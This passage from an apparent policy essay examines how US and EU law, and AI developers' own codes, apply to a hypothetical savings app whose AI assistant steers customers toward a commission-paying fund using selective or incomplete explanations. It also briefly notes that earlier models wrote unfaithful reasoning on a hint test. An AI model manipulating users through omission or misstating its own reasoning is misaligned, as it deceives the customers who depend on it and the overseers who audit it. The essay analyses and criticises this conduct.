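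In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The commission does not have to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The EU's AI Act has nothing as clear about the customers who lose 95 euros each.

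Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission to take up a case. An American version of the savings app would also answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission if it counted as an investment adviser. Advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty and must disclose conflicts of interest, such as the app's sales commission.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

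The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model that might power the app's assistant. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, including harmful manipulation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Developers who sign the code have to test their models for this risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They usually also have to use independent evaluators. The AI Office has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

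This is more outside checking than any company voluntarily offers the savings app's customers. But the evaluators examine what a model could do on a large scale, so they don't check what the app's owner, who has signed no agreement, has told the model to say about Fund A.

### What AI companies promise

Several AI developers have published rules for their own models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints." By default, the assistant also should not withhold information that would materially change what a user believes to be true. But companies that build on the model can override some of these honesty defaults, and steering users to earn a commission would serve the app owner's agenda rather than one of the assistant's own.

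Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, covers the fund more directly. Under it, Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, which would rule out both the incomplete text and the steering text if Claude knew about the commission. A company that deploys Claude can restrict its answers but cannot direct it to manipulate users against their own interests. Claude's written reasoning should also reflect "the true reasoning underlying Claude's behavior". Earlier Claude models' low scores on the hint test suggest that this standard of faithfulness is hard to meet.

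In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing "harm at severe scale". A model that reached the threshold would need stronger safeguards. An assistant that sold overpriced funds would almost certainly not reach it.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to a report in THE Journal that month, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft did not yet govern training, but Microsoft planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

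In each case the company mainly checks itself. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but they usually report on dangerous capabilities, and the company decides what to publish. A written promise can still have legal force. If a company told American consumers that its assistant never manipulates them and knew this was false, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive.

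### What the rules miss

The savings app would break some of these rules and escape others.

| Rule | Does it reach the explanation of Fund A? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | Showing significant harm and a changed decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Fund advice is not on the high-risk list |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Probably not | The customer makes the decision |
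| EU consumer directive | Yes | Someone has to discover the commission's role |
| MiFID II | Yes, if the app gives investment advice | The commission can appear far from the explanation |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | No | Financial services are outside it, and it is only a proposal |
| Section 5, United States | Yes | Consumers cannot bring a case themselves |
| Developers' own rules | Some do | The developer may not know what the app's owner is doing |

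EU consumer law and Section 5 both cover misleading omissions, so they can apply to explanations that are true but selective. Deciding which omissions matter is difficult. The owner can argue that an explanation has to be short and that commissions appear in the fund documents. An authority would then have to show that the commission decided the ranking, which is easy only with access to the points table.

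The same lack of access makes the other gaps worse. The owner's sales tests could show how many people each text persuaded, but the owner is not required to compare the texts with a balanced summary or to keep the results. Customers who lose 95 euros each have little reason to hire a lawyer, and most will not know that they lost anything. They can complain to an authority, but it can decline to investigate.

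### What would a stronger rule contain?

A rule that closed these gaps could apply whenever a company explains a recommendation from which it profits. Lawmakers could assemble most of it from rules that already exist elsewhere:

- The explanation must name every principal factor behind the result, as American lenders already must when they refuse credit. For a ranking, this has to include whatever put the first option ahead of the second. Otherwise the owner could cite the 30 points for risk level, which Fund B also received.
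- Any payment that affected the result must appear in the explanation itself. This would extend the idea in Article 26(4)(b) to financial services and to systems that only recommend.
- The company must keep its instructions to the model, the explanations it tested and the results for a fixed period. A missing record would count against it.
- An authority must be able to add up small losses across all customers and rely on controlled tests, without identifying which customers the explanation misled.
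- An independent examiner must be able to query the system and read those records in confidence. A consumer group should be able to request an examination if it has reasonable grounds.

Under this rule, the owner would have to write something close to the faithful text, "Fund A came first because we earn a commission on it." Few customers would then buy Fund A on the app's recommendation, so the owner would more likely remove the commission from the ranking.

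The rule allows companies to test which explanations sell best. Klenk's account would support a ban on this, because it holds that a text is manipulative when it is chosen for its sales, but authorities would then have to prove why a company chose each sentence. Requiring a complete explanation is easier to enforce and removes much of the benefit of choosing text for its sales. A company could still add the line about seven in ten customers, but only next to the disclosure of the commission.

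### The case against it

Businesses already complain about the number of rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only gave more time without fixing this. Retail associations responded to the Digital Fairness Act by asking for better enforcement of existing law and no unnecessary burdens on compliant companies (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). They have a point here, because existing consumer law already forbids much of what the savings app does.

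Better enforcement would still require evidence, which the rules on records and examiners are mainly meant to provide. The cost of complying would vary by company. The savings app's ranking program adds up three numbers, so naming the decisive factor would cost almost nothing. A small shop that uses another company's language model might not know what produced a recommendation. Lawmakers could exempt small companies from regular examinations but still require them to disclose payments, since every company knows about its own payments.

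A strict duty of faithfulness could also be impossible to meet, because nobody can guarantee that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Companies might respond by offering no explanations, which would leave customers worse informed. A more realistic rule would require companies to disclose the influences they know about or could find with standard tests, such as removing the commission and checking whether the recommendation changes.

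Lawmakers should also expect technical standards to take longer than planned. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI, and European Parliament Research reports that only one had appeared by October 2026. A law that depended on a standard test of whether explanations are honest could face the same delay.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A company has a legitimate interest in hiding the details of its model from competitors and from people who would exploit them, such as fraudsters trying to pass a credit check. But a confidential examination reveals nothing to either group, and the ruling in C-203/22 already requires companies to give disputed secrets to a court or authority. A company seems to have less reason to keep the existence of a commission secret from the person who pays for it.

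The rule could also discourage useful persuasion. A company with an honest app might hesitate to tell customers that Fund B could leave them 1,900 euros better off, for fear that an examiner would call the figure one-sided. A vague ban on "steering" might deter companies from letting chatbots debunk conspiracy theories. This is a good reason to limit the rule to recommendations from which the company profits and to define the breach as leaving out a principal factor. The company with the honest app could then argue forcefully for Fund B, because the fund's low charges would be both the argument and the actual reason for the recommendation.
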